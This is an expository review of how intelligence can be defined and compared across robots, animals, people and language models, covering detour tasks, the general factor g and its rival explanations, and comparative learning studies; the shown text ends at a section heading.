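# Defining intelligence across physical, biological and artificial systems

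## What a definition of intelligence has to do

Intelligence is the everyday word for whatever lets a person, an animal or a machine deal well with problems. Psychologists have tested it in people for more than a century, biologists look for it in other species, and computer scientists try to build it, but they have never agreed on what it is. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists some seventy definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers. Eighteen years later, when *NSF Workshop Report* (Gogola, Joyce and colleagues, 2025) described a meeting of neuroscientists who study animals from flies to macaques, the field still had no agreed definition.

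Most of the people who wrote those definitions were thinking of humans. A definition that also covers crows, robots and perhaps single cells has to pick out something that all of them could have. There are two broad candidates. One is a set of generic abilities, which can be described without naming a goal. Examples are reasoning, learning, memory and error correction, which means noticing a departure from an intended result and reducing it. The other is goal-applied ability, which can be described only by what it contributes to a stated goal, such as planning a route to food. The difference matters when someone uses it to rank things.

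### Three ways round a barrier

In the first chapter of *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James compared how iron filings, Romeo and a frog respond to a barrier. The filings fly towards a magnet, but if a card covers its poles, they press against the card forever. Romeo, separated from Juliet by a wall, climbs it. A frog under an upturned jar of water bumps its nose, searches about, and swims down and round the rim to reach the air. The filings follow a fixed path whether or not it gets them to the magnet, while Romeo and the frog vary their path to reach a fixed end. James took this choice of means to an end as the mark of mind.

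Barriers are useful for comparing systems because almost anything that moves can meet one. *The detour paradigm in animal cognition* (Kabadayi, Bobrowicz and Osvath, 2017) lists at least 127 detour studies on at least 96 species. The three systems below face the same sort of problem.

Start with a device not much cleverer than a thermostat, which compares a room's temperature with a set value and switches the heating to close the gap. A robot running a "Bug algorithm" closes a gap in distance. It has no map. It knows where the target lies relative to itself, heads straight there, and follows the edge of anything it hits. McGuire, de Croon and Tuyls (2018), in *A Comparative Study of Bug Algorithms for Robot Navigation*, reviewed the family. The simplest member leaves the wall as soon as the way to the target is clear, and some layouts defeat it. A version named Bug1 first walks all the way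 round the obstacle, remembers the point nearest the target, goes back to that point and leaves from there. Its total path $P$ obeys

$$P \le d(S,T) + 1.5\sum_i p_i$$

where $d(S,T)$ is the straight-line distance from start to target and $p_i$ is the perimeter of the $i$-th obstacle. One full circuit costs $p_i$, and walking back to the best point by the shorter way costs at most half as much again. No animal comes with a guarantee like that. But the guarantee assumes that the robot always knows its own position, and when McGuire and colleagues added realistic sensor noise to their simulations, performance fell sharply.

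The usual barrier test for crows uses a transparent cylinder, open at both ends, with food in the middle. A bird that pecks straight at the food hits the wall, so it has to go round to an opening. In *Learning and motor inhibitory control in crows and domestic chickens* (Wascher, Allen and Szipl, 2021), crows got the food without hitting the wall on 73% of trials on average, and chickens on 23%. There were only four crows, with scores ranging from 30% to 100%. All four had taken part in earlier experiments, but none of the nine chickens had.

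The AI-controlled robot comes from *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a study at the company Anthropic in which language models steered a simulated four-legged robot by camera. In a task with a visible goal behind invisible walls, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 15% and its successor, Opus 4.7, scored 3%. Both models are now old. Across all eleven navigation tasks, a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, scored 54 out of 100, compared with about 40 for Opus 4.6. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) has since started testing language models on ten household and industrial tasks with a simulated humanoid.

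Ranked by result, the wall-follower Bug1 comes first, the crow second and Opus 4.6 last. Ranking them by the abilities each has available reverses the order. Opus 4.6 can write a program to control a robot and rewrite it after a failed attempt, the crow can learn which colour hides food and then learn the opposite, and Bug1 can go round obstacles.

Nobody has run all three on one barrier, so the ranking by result is only rough. A closer comparison uses a box in which a chick sees a goal, turns its back on it, and has to choose among four compartments, two of which lead to the goal. Judged by result, robots in a copy of the box did about as well as chicks, with 22 of 24 choosing correctly. The robots had no built-in map and no stored record of where the goal was, so success does not require a mental picture of the goal. As Kabadayi and colleagues point out, this leaves open whether the chicks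 use one.

Inferring an ability from an achievement is therefore risky, even within biology. Researchers have explained detours by inhibition (holding back the direct reach), working memory, planning, insight and plain learning, and the review found little agreement on which of these a detour needs. In one study, the scores of dogs and wolves at walking round a barrier did not correlate with their scores at reaching round one. If both tasks relied on a single generic ability, one would expect the scores to correlate.

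AI researchers also disagree about how much success at tasks should count in a definition of intelligence. Wang (2019), in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, defined intelligence by how a system works, as adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources. Crosby and Shevlin (2020) replied that success at tasks should count for somewhat more, because people use the word that way when they describe animals and human experts. The biologist Michael Hochberg later based a framework on the distinction between generic abilities and abilities applied to goals.

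### Definitions, theories and measures

Some of the disagreement about intelligence arises because people often confuse definitions, theories and measures. A definition settles what a word applies to. A theory explains how those things work and predicts what they will do. A measure is a procedure that yields a number. The three are easy to tell apart in the case of fever, which is defined as raised body temperature, explained by the immune system and measured with a thermometer.

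The definitions in Legg and Hutter's collection vary widely. The psychologist N. E. Haggerty gave only a list of generic abilities: "Sensation, perception, association, memory, imagination, discrimination, judgement and reasoning." The AI researcher Ben Goertzel defined intelligence entirely in terms of goals: "Achieving complex goals in complex environments". John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", tried to take a middle position by defining intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". By this definition, a strong leg or a sharp eye may help a robot reach its target but doesn't make it more intelligent.

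The most notorious definition in the collection is the psychologist Edwin Boring's, given as "Intelligence is what is measured by intelligence tests." Boring's original wording, in his 1923 magazine article *Intelligence as the Tests Test It*, was "Intelligence is what the tests test". He called this a narrow definition and offered it as a place to start "until further scientific observation allows us to extend the definition". He had a measure that gave stable results but no theory of what lay behind it, and he was trying not to claim more than that. Deary, Cox and Hill (2021), in *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, go further and argue that the remark was not Boring's opinion, only what someone ignorant of the research would think. That seems too generous, because Boring ended the article by listing what one could say about intelligence on exactly this definition.

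He also offered a still useful analogy, suggesting that intelligence, as a generic ability, is like power in physics, and that a special ability such as arithmetic is like a machine that uses the power for some purpose. We can observe power only through a machine, so on this view we can observe a generic ability only when it is used for something.

Because the word "intelligence" is already in use, its definition can't be entirely arbitrary. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap listed four requirements for a concept that replaces a vague everyday one, and Pei Wang quotes them in the online book *A General Theory of Intelligence*. The new concept should resemble the old one in most uses, be exact, be fruitful (help people state general laws), and be as simple as the other three requirements permit. In his own version, Wang replaces exactness with a sharp boundary. Chen (2026) has used Carnap's list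 to judge six definitions of intelligence. These are good rules for defining any concept, but they don't address the problems that arise when comparing things as different as a crow and a computer program.

### Competence, performance and kinds

We can observe a system's performance, which is what it does in a particular test, but not its competence, which is what it is able to do.

Young ravens show the gap. In *The Development of Motor Self-Regulation in Ravens*, the birds learned to take food from the end of an opaque cylinder, then for weeks had trouble doing the same when the cylinder was transparent. They knew the solution, but the sight of the food interfered with their using it. A tester who used only the transparent cylinder would have concluded that they could not solve the problem. Parrots also did badly on the transparent cylinder, and Kabadayi, Krasheninnikova and colleagues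 (2017) asked in *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* whether the birds' self-regulation or the cylinder task was at fault.

The same thing happens with machines. Berman and colleagues gave language models a cursor that they could move over the camera image to find out what object was at that point and how far away it was. On a set of ten robot-arm tasks, the success rate of one model, Claude Mythos Preview, rose from 6% to 32%, although the model itself had not changed. Probably neither figure measures its competence, but the lower one was plainly a poor guide to it.

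A system may also fail because it never learned what the task was. Experimenters can't tell a crow the rules, so they use rewards to teach it. Legg and Hutter warn in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) that this method doesn't separate solving the task from learning what the task is, and that any reward-based test of machines has the same problem.

Another confusion is between comparing people with each other and comparing people with other species. Research on human intelligence is mostly about how people differ from one another. Its best-known result is the general factor, or g, a single statistical factor that summarises the positive correlations between people's scores on different mental tests. According to Deary and colleagues, g accounts for about 40% of the differences in those scores. If everybody reasoned equally well, reasoning would contribute nothing to g, even though people would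 still be reasoning. Because g describes only variation among people, we cannot tell from g alone what people have that crows lack.

Among Wascher's birds, crows that quickly learned which colour hid the food also quickly learned the reverse (a correlation of 0.86 across seven birds). Six chickens showed no such link (−0.14). The two species did not differ significantly in how many trials they needed at either stage. Correlations from six or seven birds are shaky, but the general point does not depend on them. How individuals of one kind differ from each other does not determine how that kind differs from another, and the same pattern need not appear in the other kind. IQ has the same limitation, because an IQ score is a person's position within a group of people.

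### Four tests

A definition of intelligence meant for every kind of system has to apply to each kind, put different systems on one scale, and still exclude some things. It also has to separate ability from luck, outside help and stored answers.

Definitions based on human examples cover too few kinds of system. A machine passes the Turing test if it is mistaken for a person in conversation, and Wang, in *A General Theory of Intelligence*, calls this a ridiculous way to judge an animal or an alien. Boring's definition does not cover the crow either, as he recognized. He refused to count an animal's maze as an intelligence test until someone had shown by correlation that it shared the common factor. Legg and Hutter's survey *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) sets as its standard a test that would work on anything "from a fly to a machine learning algorithm".

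A definition can cover two systems without providing a way to compare them. For example, a crow's 73% with a cylinder and a language model's 15% with invisible walls are both percentages, but they don't measure the same thing. Wang (2022), in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, adds that even a sound comparison may hold only between some pairs of systems, or may have no natural unit, so that "more intelligent than" makes sense but "twice as intelligent" does not. A single scale is easy to construct, but it should also keep the resemblance to the ordinary word "intelligence" that Carnap requires. Counting offspring would fail this requirement because, as Legg and Hutter remark, it might make bacteria the most intelligent life on Earth.

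James's criterion excludes the iron filings, but it is much less clear that it excludes Bug1, which has a fixed end and varies its path with every obstacle. James would have answered that in an intelligent agent the idea of the end helps to produce the action, but that requires saying what counts as a robot having an idea. Wang instead requires an intelligent system to change its solutions with experience; a system that always gives the same solution to the same problem runs on what he calls instinct. This excludes Bug1, the thermostat and every conventional program, however hard the problems it solves. A definition that excludes nothing is not necessarily wrong, since intelligence might diminish by degrees without ever reaching zero, but its scale should then score the filings very close to zero.

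The remaining question, about luck, help and stored answers, causes the most trouble in practice. A robot that sets off in a random direction whenever it hits a wall will leave some mazes quickly by luck, which is not evidence of ability. Repeating the test rules out most such luck. In the box with four compartments, a random choice is right half the time, so the chance of 22 or more correct choices out of 24 is about one in 56,000. The robots were not lucky, but they were not planning either, so a tester who has ruled out luck still does not know which ability produced the correct choices.

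Outside help is harder to subtract from a system's score. Berman and colleagues paired their language models with MolmoAct, a separate program already trained to turn camera images and an instruction into movements of a robot arm. Every language model finished far more kitchen tasks with MolmoAct than alone, but MolmoAct by itself did better than any of the pairs. On three new tasks that MolmoAct could not do alone, adding the strongest language models did help. Testers should decide before scoring whether the helper is part of the system, because a definition that leaves this open lets them choose the ranking they prefer.

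A definition of intelligence also has to deal with stored answers, which can look like problem-solving. More than a century ago, the psychologist Edward Thorndike let chickens use a detour some 75 to 80 times and then opened a shortcut, which they tended to ignore. To an observer who saw only their last successful detours, the chickens would have seemed to be solving a problem. Language models may be relying on stored answers on a larger scale, because so many standard problems appear in their training text. Berman and colleagues had this concern about familiar exercises such as balancing a pendulum, so they invented a pinball-like game that was new to the models. All the models did badly when they had to control the flippers directly. This result is consistent with reliance on stored answers, but the game is chaotic and may also be harder than balancing a pendulum.

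## Ability hierarchies in people, from Spearman in 1904 to Carroll in 1993

A single good score is weak evidence of general ability, because it can come from luck, help or a memorized answer. The English psychologist Charles Spearman looked at many scores together. If people who do well at one task also tend to do well at very different ones, the tasks probably have something in common. Spearman set out to measure how much.

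### What Spearman measured

In *General Intelligence*, Spearman (1904) tested 123 people, most of them schoolchildren. Twenty-four were pupils at a village school in Berkshire. Each child judged which of two notes was higher, which of two grey cards was darker and which of two identical-looking cartridges was heavier. Spearman recorded the smallest difference the child could judge correctly about eight times in ten. To estimate intelligence, he obtained a ranking of the pupils by brightness at school work and asked the two oldest children to rank the others for common sense outside it. He relied on rankings because the first intelligence test, by Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon, was not published until 1905.

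At a preparatory school that mainly trained boys for Harrow, Spearman used examination results in classics, French, English and mathematics, along with a pitch test and a ranking in music. The correlations among these six measures were all positive, ranging from 0.40 between pitch and music to 0.83 between classics and French. Psychologists now call this pattern the positive manifold.

Spearman then made a much bolder claim. Errors of measurement lower a correlation, and he had a formula to undo the damage:

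$$r_{\text{true}}=\frac{r_{pq}}{\sqrt{r_{pp}\,r_{qq}}}$$

Here $r_{pq}$ is the average observed correlation between two kinds of measure, and $r_{pp}$ and $r_{qq}$ are the average correlations among separate measures of each kind. In the village, the intelligence rankings correlated with the sense tests at 0.38 and with each other at 0.55, and the sense tests correlated with each other at 0.25. The corrected value is within a few hundredths of 1. Spearman concluded that what the intelligence rankings had in common was also what the sense tests had in common. To check the method, he had a man and a woman shoot at the same series of numbered bands on a target. Their hits correlated at only 0.52, and the formula raised this to the correct value of 1.00.

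A sample of 24 children was small for such a strong conclusion. The formula also depends heavily on the figures under the square root, and for several results from the preparatory school Spearman had to guess how reliable his pitch test was. He was more careful about what the common element might be, attributing the correlations to "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)" and leaving its nature for later work. Psychologists still disagree about whether there is one such function or several.

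### The one-factor model

In Spearman's model, a person's score on test $i$ has two parts:

$$x_i=\lambda_i g+s_i$$

The general factor $g$ is the same for every test. The loading $\lambda_i$ is the strength with which test $i$ depends on it, and $s_i$ is specific to that test and includes measurement error. Scores and $g$ both have mean 0 and variance 1 across the population, and the specific parts do not correlate with $g$ or with each other. Multiplying two scores together and averaging over people therefore leaves only one term, so the correlation between tests $i$ and $j$ is

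$$r_{ij}=\lambda_i\lambda_j$$

Take four tests with loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. Their six correlations are:

| Pair | Product of loadings | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.8 × 0.7 | 0.56 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.8 × 0.6 | 0.48 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.8 × 0.5 | 0.40 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.7 × 0.6 | 0.42 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.7 × 0.5 | 0.35 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.6 × 0.5 | 0.30 |

The "tetrad difference" compares two ways of pairing off the four tests:

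$$r_{12}r_{34}-r_{13}r_{24}=(0.56)(0.30)-(0.48)(0.35)=0.168-0.168=0$$

Each product contains all four loadings exactly once, so under the model the two products must be equal whatever the loadings are. A researcher can therefore check the model against observed correlations without knowing the loadings. The difference between the two products is called the tetrad difference. For classics, French, English and mathematics in Spearman's table, it is 0.009. Another pairing of the same four subjects gives 0.062, a difference that chance could easily produce in a school of fewer than forty boys.

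The square of a loading is the share of a test's variance that $g$ accounts for. In the example, these shares are 64%, 49%, 36% and 25%, which average 43.5%. Real data are similar. In *Analysis of rare coding variants in schizophrenia-associated genes and generalised cognition*, $g$ accounted for 38.9% of the variance in four tests taken by 76,783 people in the UK Biobank, a large British health study.

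The model fails when two tests share something besides $g$. If tests 1 and 2 both involved vocabulary and this raised their correlation from 0.56 to 0.66, the tetrad difference would be 0.03 instead of zero. Spearman had already seen an example when he compared two Latin exercises with two French ones. The corrected correlation was 0.86, so each language had something the other lacked.

### From separate abilities to three strata

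The American psychologist L. L. Thurstone built his theory on such groups of similar tests. In 1938 he proposed seven abilities: verbal fluency, verbal comprehension, spatial visualisation, number, associative memory, reasoning and perceptual speed. In his original model they were uncorrelated, so a person's skill with words did not predict their skill with shapes. As Reuwsaat, Poltronieri and colleagues (2026) recount in *Giftedness*, Thurstone added a general factor after he tested children of widely differing ability and found that the seven abilities were not fully independent.

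Raymond Cattell instead split general intelligence into fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, and crystallised intelligence, the knowledge and skill a person has already acquired. The two age differently. According to Deary and colleagues, average scores for vocabulary and general knowledge hold fairly steady from young adulthood into old age, while those for abstract reasoning and processing speed fall. In Cattell's view, a good stock of stored answers is one kind of intelligence, and not just a nuisance for the tester. His student John Horn later extended the list to nine or ten broad abilities.

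By then psychologists had published hundreds of factor analyses using different tests, and the results were hard to compare. John Carroll reanalysed more than 460 of these datasets in *Human Cognitive Abilities* (1993). He derived narrow abilities from correlations among tests, broad abilities from correlations among the narrow ones, and a general factor, $g$, from correlations among the broad ones. The resulting hierarchy had three levels, or strata, with more than seventy narrow abilities at the bottom, eight broad abilities in the middle and $g$ at the top. The broad abilities were fluid intelligence, crystallised intelligence, memory and learning, visual perception, auditory perception, retrieval, cognitive speed and processing speed. Deary and colleagues note that Carroll found positive correlations and a general component in every study, including those by researchers who had denied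 that a general component existed.

Carroll's hierarchy was close enough to the Cattell-Horn list for Kevin McGrew to combine them in 1997. Many intelligence tests are now based on the result, the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model. A later version has 16 broad abilities, including smell and touch, and more than 80 narrow ones.

Carroll and Horn disagreed about general ability, or $g$, even though the theory is named after both of them. Carroll thought the evidence for $g$ was overwhelming, whereas Horn rejected it and stopped at the broad abilities. Factor analysis cannot easily settle this. Eight broad abilities have 28 correlations among them. Carroll's model reproduces those correlations from eight loadings on $g$, while a model without $g$ estimates all 28 separately. Kovacs and Conway (2016) explain in *Process Overlap Theory* that the model with $g$ is a restricted version of the one without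 it, so data that fit the first will usually fit the second. Carroll's model uses fewer parameters, but that alone does not show that $g$ is an ability.

Anderson (2017), in *Binet's Error*, describes an analysis of about 1,000 people in which Jan-Eric Gustafsson found that fluid intelligence and $g$ were statistically the same factor. If so, Horn accepted the top factor in Carroll's hierarchy under another name, and the two disagreed less than it seems. The result doesn't explain what fluid intelligence is, and the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model doesn't explain how people solve problems. Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021), in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, call the model an excellent description of how abilities correlate, but not a psychological theory.

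### A general factor without a general ability

When all the correlations in a table are positive, factor analysis can extract a general factor that correlates positively with every test. Kovacs and Conway stress that this is a mathematical necessity. Their point resembles Stephen Jay Gould's claim that $g$ is a product of the statistical method, a claim that Deary and colleagues reject. The two positions can be reconciled. No theorem forces people's test scores to correlate positively, so the positive manifold is a real discovery about people. But extracting a general factor from those correlations adds no evidence that a single thing causes them.

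People who are good at vocabulary tests tend to be good at mentally rotating shapes, but this correlation does not show that any of them uses the same ability for both. Brain damage can impair spatial ability and spare verbal ability, or the reverse, which is hard to explain if both depend on one general ability.

Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 how a general factor could arise without one. He supposed that the mind contains a large pool of small, independent processes, which he called bonds, and that each test draws on a random sample of them. Two tests then correlate because their samples overlap. If test $i$ uses $n_i$ equally important bonds, test $j$ uses $n_j$, and they share $n_{ij}$, the correlation is

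$$r_{ij}=\frac{n_{ij}}{\sqrt{n_i n_j}}$$

Suppose there are 10,000 bonds, of which test 1 uses 6,400 and test 2 uses 4,900. Random samples of these sizes will share about 3,136 bonds. Dividing 3,136 by 5,600, the geometric mean of the two sample sizes, gives a correlation of 0.56, the same as loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 gave. With 3,600 and 2,500 bonds for tests 3 and 4, Thomson's model reproduces all six correlations in the table, and the tetrad difference is again zero, so it is impossible to tell from the test scores which model produced them.

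*A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) lists objections to sampling theory by Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck. Some very narrow tests load heavily on $g$, although one would expect them to use few bonds. Scores for repeating digits forwards and backwards correlate only modestly, although the tasks look alike. Losing bonds from a shared pool should cause general impairment, yet brain damage sometimes causes very specific impairment. Thomson also never identified the bonds with any psychological process, which makes his theory hard to test.

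Van der Maas and colleagues proposed a different mechanism, mutualism, in which abilities help each other to grow. They compare the mind to a lake. If lakes with clean water also tended to have more kinds of plants and fish, factor analysis would yield a general factor for lakes, but a biologist could explain it by the ways in which water, plants and fish affect one another. In their model, each mental process $x_i$ grows according to

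$$\frac{dx_i}{dt}=a_ix_i\left(1-\frac{x_i}{K_i}\right)+a_i\sum_{j\ne i}\frac{M_{ij}x_jx_i}{K_i}$$

The first term makes the process grow at a rate $a_i$ and level off at a limit $K_i$. The second adds the growth due to every other process, and $M_{ij}$ is the strength of each effect.

Two processes are enough to see how this produces a correlation. Let each help the other with strength $M$. Growth stops when $x_1=K_1+Mx_2$ and $x_2=K_2+Mx_1$, and solving these equations gives

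$$x_1=\frac{K_1+MK_2}{1-M^2},\qquad x_2=\frac{K_2+MK_1}{1-M^2}$$

Each adult ability now depends on both limits. Even if the limits have equal variance and do not correlate across people, the abilities correlate at $2M/(1+M^2)$, which is 0.38 for $M=0.2$. In this model, the general factor results from development, and no one starts with a general ability.

Mutualism can be tested by following people over time. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* reports a study of 785 people aged 14 to 25, of whom 566 took the tests twice, about a year and a half apart. Those with larger vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and those who reasoned better gained more vocabulary. A mutualism model fitted these changes better than a model with a single $g$. This is good evidence for the mechanism, although the study covers only two abilities,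 at an age when much of their growth is over. Gilles Gignac has objected that $g$ is already stable at age three, when mutualism should have had little time to work. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017) dispute his premise in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*.

Process overlap theory, from Kovacs and Conway, is a descendant of Thomson's idea that puts named processes in place of anonymous bonds. Some are specific to a domain, such as handling words or shapes. Others are executive processes, which include keeping a goal in mind and ignoring distractions. Many different tests draw on the executive processes, but no single process is necessary for every item. Conway and colleagues give the probability that person $p$ gets item $i$ right as

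$$P=\prod_{l=1}^{D}\frac{e^{z_l}}{1+e^{z_l}},\qquad z_l=\sum_{m=1}^{C}a_{il}(\Theta_{plm}-b_{il})$$

Here $\Theta_{plm}$ is the person's level on process $m$ in domain $l$, $b_{il}$ is the item's difficulty in that domain, and $a_{il}$ is how sharply the item separates strong from weak performers. Strengths within a domain are added together, but the chances of meeting each domain's demands are multiplied. Someone with a 90% chance of meeting an item's verbal demands and a 50% chance of meeting its executive demands will answer correctly 45% of the time. Perfect verbal ability would raise this only to 50%. Weak executive processes therefore lower a person's scores on many kinds of test, which makes the scores correlate.

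Process overlap theory is more specific than Thomson's theory and also explains why there are broad abilities. Its weak point is its account of executive processes, which Conway and colleagues admit the original theory treated as a black box. If these processes worked as a single unit, the theory would come close to reinstating the general ability it was meant to replace. At least one defender of $g$ welcomed the theory in a reply titled *A g Theorist on Why Kovacs and Conway's Process Overlap Theory Amplifies, Not Opposes, g Theory* (2016).

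On all these accounts, $g$ resembles an economic index, which summarises how companies are doing but does not cause any of them to do well. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues contrast such an index with a set of cheap thermometers, whose readings agree because a real temperature causes them.

### The case for a causal g

Jensen, one of the best-known defenders of a causal $g$, suggested that it reflects a property that affects all mental processes, such as their speed, much as a faster processor speeds up every program on a computer. He explicitly denied that $g$ is itself a mental process, and supporters of a causal $g$ do not have to claim that it is.

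There is some evidence for this. In an inspection-time test, a person sees two lines very briefly and says which is longer, and the tester finds the shortest exposure at which the answers are still reliable. According to Anderson, this measure correlates with IQ at around 0.5, which is high for such a simple task. Critics reply that attention and strategy may explain part of the correlation. Physical measures have done less well. According to Kovacs and Conway, the condition of the brain's white matter, a promising candidate, explains only about 10% of the variance in $g$.

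The general factor is also robust. Deary and colleagues point out that when the same people take two different sets of varied tests, the general factors from the two sets correlate highly. Test scores at age 11 correlate at 0.6 to 0.7 with scores at about age 80. A general factor also appears in the genetic data, where it accounts on average for 58.4% of the genetic variance in seven tests, though the figure for single tests ranges from 9% to 95%. *Distinguishing specific from broad genetic associations between external correlates and common factors* related this genetic factor to 20 other traits and found significant associations with 15. Five traits, including educational attainment and lifespan, also showed signs of more specific genetic links.

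These results make it very unlikely that $g$ is an accident of the tests chosen. They are weaker evidence for a single cause, because two varied sets of tests drawing on one pool of bonds would also yield similar general factors, and under mutualism a gene that affected one ability would indirectly affect the others. Deary and colleagues say that the cause of the correlations remains a mystery. Researchers have searched for more than a century without agreeing on a cause, which counts somewhat against there being just one.

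### Lone systems and other species

Because $g$ describes differences within a population, its estimate depends on which population researchers test. In the four-test example, suppose a selective school admits pupils whose variance in $g$ is a quarter of the general population's, with all else equal. The correlation between tests 1 and 2 falls from 0.56 to 0.24, even though no pupil's abilities have changed.

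The general factor, $g$, describes differences between individuals, so a system on its own has no $g$. Kovacs and Conway imagine the last survivor of a meteor strike, who would still have mental abilities and limitations but no general factor. The same is true of a single robot, or of a thousand copies of it that all get the same scores. Researchers can compare a new system's scores with those of a human population, but this assumes that the tests work the same way for the system as for people.

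Finding a general factor in two species does not put them on one scale. Analysts usually set the mean of the factor to 0 and its standard deviation to 1 within the group they study. A crow at +1 is cleverer than most crows, but its score can't be compared with a person's. The same limit applies to the general factors that researchers have since reported in other animals and in collections of AI models. *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition* describes the common factor it found in dogs as only a statistical construct until further evidence validates it.

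Comparing two groups requires measurement invariance, which means that a test measures the same thing in the same way in both. For group $k$, the one-factor model becomes

$$x_i^{(k)}=\tau_i^{(k)}+\lambda_i^{(k)}g+s_i^{(k)}$$

where the intercept $\tau_i$ is the expected score of someone whose $g$ is zero on a shared scale. The same tests have to depend on the same factor in both groups. The loadings must match, so that an extra unit of $g$ adds the same amount to a score in either group. The intercepts must match too, or equally able members of the two groups will get different scores. A stricter version also requires the specific parts to vary equally.

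The intercepts could easily have differed in the cylinder test, where the crows had experience of experiments and the chickens did not. If this experience added 0.8 to each crow's score on a test with a loading of 0.8, a tester who ignored it would overestimate the crows' $g$ by one unit.

Invariance is hard to establish even within our own species. IQ scores rose over much of the twentieth century, a trend known as the Flynn effect. Kovacs and Conway report gains of as much as 15 points per generation on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of reasoning with patterns, but only two or three points in half a century on vocabulary and mental arithmetic. A rise in $g$ alone would have raised all these scores in proportion to their loadings on $g$. Such uneven gains suggest that at least some of the tests do not measure $g$ in the same way across generations.

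Anderson argues that differences between people of the same age depend mainly on processing speed, whereas the changes that come with growing up depend mainly on executive processes. A younger child with a high IQ and an older child with a low IQ can have the same mental age but different strengths and weaknesses. If he is right, a single scale is misleading for comparing children with adults, even when the comparison is between a person and their younger self.

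Researchers can hardly begin the checks for a crow and a person, or a crow and a program. They would need enough tests that both could take, scores that varied within each group, and evidence that the tests depended on the same factor in both. Vocabulary and arithmetic tests, which are standard for people, cannot be used with a crow.

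## Testing animals for general intelligence, from the 1890s to the 2020s

Psychologists compared the intelligence of different species by studying how animals learn, since they could not test them on school subjects. In the 1890s Edward Thorndike shut hungry cats in wooden "puzzle boxes" and timed how long they took to escape and reach food by pulling a loop of string or pressing a lever. Their times fell gradually and unevenly over many trials. If a cat had understood the latch, its times should have dropped suddenly and stayed low. Thorndike concluded that the cats learned by trial and error, and he saw much the same in dogs and chicks.

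### Ranking species by how they learn

Thorndike inferred from such similarities that all animals have the same kind of intelligence. Macphail (1987) recounts in *The comparative psychology of intelligence* that later psychologists often assumed the same. B. F. Skinner, for example, expected rats and people to differ only in complexity and in language. The assumption helped make the albino rat the field's standard animal, because if all animals learn alike, psychologists can study whichever is cheapest.

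M. E. Bitterman thought the assumption too important to accept without testing. In the 1960s he and his colleagues tested fish, turtles, pigeons, rats and monkeys on two kinds of problem. In serial reversal learning, an animal learns which of two options brings food, and then the experimenter repeatedly switches them. Rats adapt faster with each switch. In probability learning, one option pays off on, say, 70% of trials and the other on the remaining 30%. An animal that always picks the better option gets food on 70% of trials, while one that picks each option as often as it pays off gets food on only $0.7^2+0.3^2=58\%$.

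Bitterman described improving at reversals and sticking to the better option as "ratlike", and the alternatives as "fishlike". He used a spatial version of each problem, where the options differed in position, and a visual version, where they differed in appearance.

| Animal | Reversal, spatial | Probability, spatial | Reversal, visual | Probability, visual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monkey | ratlike | ratlike | ratlike | ratlike |
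| Rat | ratlike | ratlike | ratlike | ratlike |
| Pigeon | ratlike | ratlike | ratlike | fishlike |
| Turtle | ratlike | ratlike | fishlike | fishlike |
| Fish | fishlike | fishlike | fishlike | fishlike |

Bitterman wrote of ascending a "phyletic scale", but in 1969 William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell objected that no such scale exists. Evolution is a branching tree, and all living species are at the tips of its branches. Rats did not descend from goldfish, so comparing the two cannot show how the rat's intelligence evolved.

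Macphail accepted this but still thought the comparison was worth making. If goldfish could form simple associations but never got better at reversals, then rats must have another mechanism for reversals, and any theory that explained everything a rat does by association would be wrong. Bitterman later withdrew the claim that goldfish never improve.

### Macphail's null hypothesis

In a 1982 book, Euan Macphail, a psychologist at the University of York, surveyed the experiments on learning in vertebrates. He concluded that none of them had shown any difference in intellect between non-human species, either in kind or in degree. He proposed as a null hypothesis that no such difference exists, to be assumed until evidence overturns it. He made an exception for humans, suggesting that we may have the same basic general intelligence as other vertebrates, plus a device for acquiring language that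 makes us much better at solving problems.

His argument depends on what Bitterman called contextual variables. A fish may fail a test because it cannot see the stimuli well, cannot easily make the response, or does not much want the food. An experimenter can't equalise these variables across species, since it makes no sense to ask whether a fish is as hungry as a rat. Bitterman's remedy was to repeat the test under many conditions, for instance at several levels of hunger, and to infer a difference in intellect only if the fish failed in all of them. This takes a long time, and few people did it.

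Macphail's favourite example was disappointment. Rats whose reward for running dropped from 256 food pellets to 16 became slower than rats that had only ever received 16. Goldfish whose reward dropped from 40 worms to four did not slow down. Bitterman inferred that rats form expectations and fish do not. On his account, a fish learns only to respond to a stimulus, and never links one stimulus with another.

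Bitterman himself later found otherwise. He trained goldfish to nose a target that showed a line on a coloured background, such as a horizontal line on red or a vertical line on green. The fish then learned that one of the lines, now on a black background, brought food. They next learned which colour brought food, and did so faster when it was the colour they had earlier seen with the rewarded line, so they must have linked the two. Rats do not always show disappointment. In a runway, they show none when the experimenter replaces a strong sugar solution with a weak one.

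One group of researchers found that pigeons did much worse than rats in a maze with arms radiating from a centre, where an efficient animal avoids arms it has already emptied of food. Macphail suspected that the test conditions caused the difference. Another group then made fairly small changes to the maze and the training, and their pigeons did as well as the first group's rats.

Macphail also pointed out that a chimpanzee that solves a hard problem has not shown that it is cleverer than a pigeon, because researchers may never have given the pigeon a suitable version of the problem. Only failures count as evidence of a difference between species, and contextual variables can explain failures.

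He used "intellect" to mean something close to a generic ability. He would have called a songbird and a bird that does not learn songs equally intelligent if they performed equally on a long series of laboratory problems. He preferred artificial tests for the same reason. An animal that forages well in its own habitat may have only good foraging mechanisms, but success at a problem its ancestors never met suggests a more general ability.

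### Replies to Macphail

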